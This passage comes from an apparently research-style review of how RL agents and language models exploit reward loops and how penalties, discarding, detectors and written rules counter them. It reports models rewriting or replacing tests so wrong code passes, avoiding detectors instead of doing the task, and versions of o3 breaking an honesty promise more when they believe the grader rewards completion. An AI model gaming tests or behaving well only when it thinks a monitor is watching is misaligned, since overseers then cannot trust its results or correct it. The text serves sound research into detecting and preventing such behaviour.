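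Other methods assign credit differently. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) trains on each failed early answer as a separate example, because otherwise nothing would penalise it. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails writes a reflection and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training rewards only the words of the reflection. The first attempt never receives credit, so the model has no direct incentive to fail on purpose or to succeed the first time.

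### Scoring the last or the best attempt

If failed attempts aren't penalized, an agent can use them to gather information. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method that sets the reward from exploratory episodes to zero and counts only the reward from later ones. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a language model the full reward of 1 for a correct answer on any attempt, so that the model can explore freely at first.

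Unscored exploration may also be useless. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) argues that an agent scored only on its final episode may spend the earlier ones on irrelevant details, such as the exact penalty for a bad action. In the corridor, such an agent could go round the loop in every attempt but the last without lowering its score.

Scoring an agent on the best of several independent attempts can also make its first attempt worse. Suppose a goal is behind the left door 60 percent of the time and behind the right door otherwise, and the agent cannot tell which. With one attempt, it should always choose left, which succeeds 60 percent of the time.

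If the agent has two attempts but no memory of the first, always choosing left still succeeds only 60 percent of the time. The best policy for two attempts is to choose left with probability 0.6 each time, which raises the chance of at least one success to 76 percent. But each attempt then succeeds only 52 percent of the time. An agent that remembers its first choice can avoid this trade-off by trying left first and then right.

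*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) found a similar pattern when it trained models on 12,000 mathematics problems to maximise the chance of at least one success in one, four or eight attempts. Models trained for more attempts gave more varied answers and solved more of the problems at some point during training. The best model for a given number of attempts at test time was the one trained for about that number, including when only one attempt was allowed.

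*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) treats success on one attempt as the more important measure in practice. It therefore looks for ways to transfer the benefits of training on several attempts to a single attempt, and reports that this transfer has high practical value.

### Actions the agent cannot undo

A deployed agent often cannot undo its actions, such as sending a message, deleting a file or dropping an object. Ye and colleagues warn that restoring a simulated state does not reverse consequences in the real world. Their method needs either a saved copy of the environment or a way to reset it and replay the agent's moves. Replay works only if the same moves always have the same effects.

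The objection is strongest against agents that rely on rewinding or repeated attempts after training. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. A rewind undoes that push. ReTRAIL's agent solved 87.5 percent of these puzzles in one attempt with rewinding and 76.6 percent without it. The lower figure better indicates how the agent would perform where its mistakes are permanent.

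The objection is weaker when retries happen only in training, as with ReAPO, or when a model revises a draft before anyone acts on it. Eysenbach and colleagues' approach is more suitable for a robot that must recover by its own movements, because the robot learns a physical way back and stops while it can still return. The approach still depends on an accurate estimate of which states the robot can leave, and the robot may have to make some irreversible mistakes to learn this.

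## Which repairs carry over to new situations

A repair that stops a loop in training may fail when the layout changes, a different loop appears or the designer switches the repair off. Whether the agent still avoids looping depends on what it learned from the repair.

### Three things an agent might learn

Suppose the corridor's designer subtracts 2 whenever the agent returns to a cell it occupied within the last four steps. Looping through the side cell now loses reward, and a fully trained agent walks to the goal. That behaviour is compatible with three different lessons:

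- Avoid this loop. The agent stays out of the side cell next to A but has learned nothing about other loops.
- Avoid the detector. The agent keeps away from whatever brings the penalty and would loop wherever the penalty does not apply.
- Do the task. The agent heads for the goal even if something else pays more.

The designer can separate them with three tests: moving the side cell to another part of the corridor, adding a six-step ring that gives a reward of 3 per trip and is too long for the four-step detector, or returning the agent to the old corridor with the detector visibly off.

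| What the agent learned | Side cell moved | New ring that the detector misses | Detector visibly off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid this loop | May loop | May loop | Walks to the goal |
| Avoid the detector | Walks to the goal | Loops | Loops |
| Do the task | Walks to the goal | Walks to the goal | Walks to the goal |

These tests only make sense after training has stopped, because any good learner that kept training in the old corridor without the penalty would return to the loop. The tests also need an agent that can generalise. An agent that stores a separate value for each cell has no estimates for new cells and cannot tell whether a detector is running. A language model may be able to generalise to new situations and tell whether a detector is running.

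Few experiments on loops test a repair outside its original setting. The household agent that Dupty and colleagues trained also repeated itself less in unseen scenes, but the repetition there was of the same kind. Pronovost and colleagues trained a Lunar Lander agent only to avoid a supervisor's interventions, and it learned to do so by keeping its craft off the ground instead of landing.

### Penalising and discarding the same exploit

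No study seems to compare penalties, termination, discarding and retries on the same reward loop. The nearest comparison concerns language models that cheat on programming tests. This evidence is indirect because a model cheats once per answer and cannot build up reward by repeating the exploit.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The environment had a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code, so wrong code could pass. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09 percent of answers. In every run without a countermeasure, the model found the loophole, usually within 80 to 100 training steps. After training, these models cheated in about 79 percent of test answers. The tests gave the function a name picked at random from ten, so the models had learned to do more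 than write one memorised line.

Wong and colleagues tried two repairs that depend on a detector. One penalized flagged answers by an amount equal to the reward for a correct answer, and the other excluded them from the update. With a perfect detector, cheating stayed near zero under the penalty and reached 0.9 percent under exclusion. Models trained with either repair also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole.

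The small rise under discarding is surprising, since no answers flagged as cheating contributed to training. Wong and colleagues point to answers that replaced the test function but were also correct. The detector did not flag these, so they kept their reward and the model learned to replace the test function more often. Unlike a penalty, discarding did not push the model away from cheating.

The difference between discarding and penalties grew when the detector made mistakes. One detector, a language model judge, was right only about half the time but flagged most of the cheating. With this judge, models learned to cheat in two of three runs with discarding, while the penalty still protected against cheating. Across all detectors, cheating rose above 20 percent in four runs with discarding and one with a penalty. But penalties did more harm to honest answers that the detector flagged by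 mistake, and models trained with discarding scored about 2.3 percent higher on the problems at the same detector accuracy.

For loops, the closest equivalent of discarding is to exclude from the update any episode that the detector cuts short. The benchmark suggests that this is a weak repair if the detector misses some loops, because training then rewards the missed loops and never discourages the detected ones. The benchmark did not include termination or retries.

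### Penalty strength and detector quality

The size of the penalty and the accuracy of the detector depend on each other. Suppose a passing answer earns 1, a failing one earns 0, and the penalty is λ times the detector's score, which lies between 0 and 1. If the detector gives cheating answers an average score of d and honest ones an average score of f, a cheating answer that passes earns 1 − λd and an honest failure earns −λf. Cheating is worth less than failing only if

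λ > 1/(d − f)

λ has to exceed 1 with a perfect detector, 1.25 with one that is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of answer, and 2.5 with one that is right 70 percent of the time on both. Wong and colleagues used a penalty equivalent to λ = 1. When they made the detector only 90 percent accurate, one of three runs learned to cheat, and the average rate of cheating was 15 percent.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, varied the strength of the penalty. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on programming problems and tested it on 60 new ones. Their detector reads the model's internal activity while the model writes code. They compared it with a self-report detector, which reads the model's activity at the end of a fixed reply of "Yes" to the question of whether it answered truthfully. The table gives the results for one set of training problems.

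| Penalty λ | Cheating among passes, HACKTRACE | Cheating among passes, self-report | Honest passes per attempt, HACKTRACE | Honest passes per attempt, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

At λ = 0.5, a shortcut that the detector recognises with certainty still earns 0.5, more than an honest failure. Jiang and colleagues say this is why weak penalties let some cheating through. The corridor has a similar threshold, at a penalty of 1 per loop. On another set of training problems, λ = 2 cut cheating to 2.4 percent with the HACKTRACE detector but left it at 15.5 percent with self-report.

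A strong penalty did not make up for a poor detector. Jiang and colleagues used a detector that looked only at the text of the code, with a penalty of λ = 10. Cheating returned to 46 percent of passing answers by step 240 because the model had shifted to shortcuts that the detector missed. This detector had separated cheating from honest answers well on the original data, so accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to how well a detector will work as the agent changes.

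Detectors can also fail to carry over. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a detector scored a cheating answer above an honest one; chance would give 0.5. In a different programming environment, one version of their detector reached 0.917, but the version that had done best in the original environment reached only 0.634. A designer who reuses a loop detector in a new environment would need to measure its accuracy there.

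These runs overstate how readily the model cheats, because the prompt stated that shortcuts were acceptable. Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in 0.9 percent of attempts. The results show how a penalty affects a model that already tends to cheat.

### A penalty on one task and cheating on another

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a penalty reduces a language model's cheating on tasks it wasn't trained on. The model has to combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to an easier one, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes.

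Six of eight models did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, of which about 1.2 percent happened to cheat. After that, several of the models that had resisted learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended up cheating on more than 96 percent of puzzles, and Khalifa and colleagues used it to compare repairs:

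| Repair | Cheating on the puzzles | Ability to solve them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that forbids tampering | Below 20% | Fell to zero under the strict wording, about 40% under the milder one |
| Prompt that invites cheating, removed after training | Almost none once removed | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
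| Cheating examples removed before imitation | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

Removing the bad examples worked best, but it requires reliably checking every solution before training. The penalty only requires a program that detects changes to the files, because a model cannot cheat in this game without changing them.

Khalifa and colleagues next gave the models ordinary programming problems they had never trained on. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, a judge model counted those that cheated. With larger penalties in the arithmetic game, a smaller share cheated. On HumanEval the share dropped from 0.38 to 0.15, and on LeetCode problems it dropped from 0.14 to 0.03.

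In the arithmetic game, the model cheated by rewriting the test, while on HumanEval it wrote code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. Learning only to avoid rewriting the test would therefore not explain why it cheated less on HumanEval. But the model may not have learned a general rule against cheating. Reinforcement learning without a penalty had made it cheat more on both kinds of task, so the penalty may only have prevented some of that increase. Even under the largest penalty, it cheated on HumanEval five times as often as it had before any of this training, when its rate was 0.03.

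Penalizing one loop might also reduce others that the same training would have encouraged, but a designer should not expect it to remove them.

How well a repair carries over probably depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on some of 26 types of programming exploit and testing them on others. After training, models from the GPT-OSS family also cheated more on the exploits they had not trained on. Qwen models showed a significant increase on those exploits only when the prompt asked them to cheat. A model that learns each exploit separately may also learn each repair separately, though the experiments did not test this.

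### Why a weak penalty sometimes works

The penalties in *Countdown-Code* worked even though they were all below 1, which meant cheating still earned more than failing. But in *HACKTRACE*, the model kept cheating at λ = 0.5. A likely explanation is that GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, and the two models differed in how often they could succeed honestly.

When a model cheats on one answer in a group of four and receives 0.25 after a penalty of 0.75, the effect on that answer depends on the other three. If they are correct and earn 1 each, the cheating answer has an advantage of −1.73 and becomes less likely, but if they fail and earn 0, it has an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely. The model could solve the arithmetic puzzles, while the model in *HACKTRACE* passed its problems honestly in less than a third of attempts, even under strong penalties.

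This fits a finding in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that adding easier problems to training can reduce cheating. It also means a weak penalty may stop an exploit on familiar tasks but fail if training continues on harder ones. In the corridor, a small penalty per loop likewise stopped being enough when the goal moved further away.

### Writing a new penalty for each exploit

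Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated the practice of patching exploits one at a time. They trained a language model to reply to counselling patients, using a reward from a second network that predicts which reply a psychologist would prefer. Every five training steps, another language model searched 32 replies for habits that the reward seemed to encourage and could add one penalty to a list. A judge then checked every reply against the list.

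Without the penalties, the reward kept rising while the model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. With them, the score late in training was 3.84. The process produced 20 penalties in 200 steps. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, and their penalties could then be removed, but the penalties for common habits had to stay because those habits persisted at a low rate.

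One of these habits was beginning replies with "Okay". Without penalties, the share of replies that did this grew from almost none to about 60 percent. With the method in place, the share grew in the same way until a penalty was added for this habit. The penalties already active did not carry over, at least for this habit.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward. They added about 15,000 comparisons that favoured replies without the known habits, then retrained the reward network. The new network was about as accurate as the old one on held-out comparisons. In a new training run, the reward rose while the benchmark score fell again, and most of the habits were different this time.

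So patching exploits one at a time can work if it continues throughout training, but fixing the known exploits and then leaving the reward unchanged did not work. Patching also addresses an exploit only after it has appeared in the model's replies. If an agent sends messages or moves objects, the first few loops may already have done damage by then.

Some repairs do not target a particular exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes in how a language model predicts the words of its task prompt, but not changes in its answers. On three tasks where ordinary training produced cheating rates of up to 100 percent, this penalty kept the rate below 3 percent without reducing accuracy. The approach suits models that receive their task as text. A loop in which the model understands the task correctly but earns more by repeating itself would be a harder test.

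### Well-behaved networks with looping neighbours

An agent that behaves well in training may have learned the task, or it may have learned one of many other policies that produce the same behavior in training. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* examined this problem in the boat race, where driving laps and going back and forth over an arrow earn the same observed reward.

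The study trained ten small networks with PPO on the hidden reward, which counts only progress round the track. All ten learned to drive laps. A search program then changed each network's weights in small steps, each chosen to make the network's actions as different as possible from the original's while keeping the observed reward about the same.

Three of the ten networks ended up going back and forth over a single arrow, making no net progress. They had first learned good behaviour from the correct reward, but a path through networks with similar observed reward led from that behaviour to the exploit.

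This shows that further training on the observed reward alone would not prevent a network from switching from laps to looping. A designer might add such training later, for example to make the boat faster, and would see no drop in reward if the switch happened. It does not show that ordinary training would follow such a path, because the program was searching for different behaviour, and seven networks did not become loopers.

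A penalty for anticlockwise steps should help by breaking the tie, because a search that preserved the reward could no longer end in that loop. The search could still find any other behaviour that earned as much as driving laps. So for this kind of exploit, a fix that stays in the reward is safer than one the designer removes once the agent behaves well.

A network that only matches the original's training score can also do better than it in new situations. In another task, a simulated fly had to find the source of a smell in the wind. The search found a policy that tracked the edge of the plume instead of flying back and forth across it. The two policies did equally well in the usual conditions, so a designer could not have chosen between them by training score, but the new one did better when the smell was sparse or the wind changed direction.

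### Putting a warning into words

A language model can turn a warning into a written rule, which might apply more widely than a change in the value of one action. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested this with models whose weights stayed fixed. In each of three rounds, the model played three episodes of a gridworld. It then saw its moves, its rewards and a one-bit warning for each unsafe step, with no explanation of the danger. It used this feedback to rewrite a short list of rules for the next round.

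In the boat race, a warning followed every step that earned a negative hidden reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drove perfect laps over 20 steps even with a fixed instruction and no warnings, earning an observed reward of 10 and a hidden reward of 20. When it revised its rules from the reward alone, the median observed and hidden rewards fell to −5 and −10, but they stayed at 10 and 20 when it also received warnings.

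Gallego describes the decline as reward hacking, but the observed reward fell too, whereas going back and forth would have earned 10. The model's own reasoning had led it from a good policy to one that was worse on both measures, so the warnings protected it from bad rules more than from a loop that earned reward. The warnings also had to be reliable. When 5 percent of safe steps brought a false warning, the hidden reward fell to −10, though it recovered at higher rates of false warnings. Gallego suggests that the model began to discount the warnings only once they were obviously inconsistent.

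Other gridworlds offer better evidence of learning. In one, the short route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. Sonnet took that route when it received no warnings and had a median hidden score of 35, but with warnings it learned to push the box sideways and scored 43. After one round, its rules stated that entering the box's cell was dangerous from the north and safe from the west.

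That rule is correct for this grid, but the real danger is the corner, so the rule could send the agent the wrong way if the designer rotated the grid. Another rule was to follow a particular eight-step path. A written warning can therefore be as narrow as "avoid this loop". But a person can read the rule, notice that it is too narrow and rewrite it, which is hard to do with a table of values or a network's weights.

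The experiments do not show whether agents learn more from words than from a numerical penalty. Both versions of the method wrote rules, but only one received warnings, so the comparison measures the benefit of the warnings. Gallego expects an ordinary learner to need thousands of updates where the language model needed between 5 and 15 episodes, but did not train one with a numerical penalty or test the rules in a changed layout. A direct test would give both kinds of learner the same warnings and then move the box.

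### Models that side with their grader

An agent that has learned to avoid a detector is hard to recognise, because it behaves well whenever it believes the detector is at work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewarded honesty, while the company's leadership wanted tasks completed. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If the first copy then behaves more honestly than the second, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes earns reward.

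They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
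| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 programming tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader, though the trend varied by test. A separate model that others had trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes as the original.

For anyone trying to repair loops, the 9 percent figure is as worrying as the 87 percent, because the late version looked honest when it believed that honesty earned reward. A designer who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that the problem was solved. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a bad behaviour may only update a model's beliefs about what earns reward in that setting. If so, penalising one loop would teach the model about its grader without removing its reason for looping.

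The evidence comes from one training run and concerns conflicts over honesty and coding style, not loops. But the same method could be used for the test with the detector off. A designer could train one copy of a model on documents that describe the grader as penalising loops and another on documents that describe it as ignoring them, then compare how often each copy loops.

### Does more varied training help?

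An agent trained on many layouts should learn to avoid more than a single loop in a single place. Clark and Amodei similarly hoped that training on many games would help after their CoastRunners experiment.

More variety may also favour an agent that works out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, proposes this hypothesis based on a deliberately simplified mathematical model. If 1,000 training updates all come from one environment, a habit that works only there can benefit from every update, and so can a strategy that works everywhere. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit benefits from only 10, while the general strategy can still benefit from all 1,000.

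In the blog post's model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if a language model seldom reasons that way before training. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more variety is needed. These are predictions, not training results, though the trend that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 is consistent with them.

Training in varied environments need not lead to reward-seeking, because doing the task as the designer intended is also a general strategy. But the reward cannot reliably favour that strategy over seeking whatever the grader rewards. Both strategies get the same reward when the grader rewards what the designer wants, but reward-seeking gets more when the grader mistakenly rewards a loop. Adding environments that contain such loops would therefore encourage reward-seeking unless the designer also corrected the reward in each of them.
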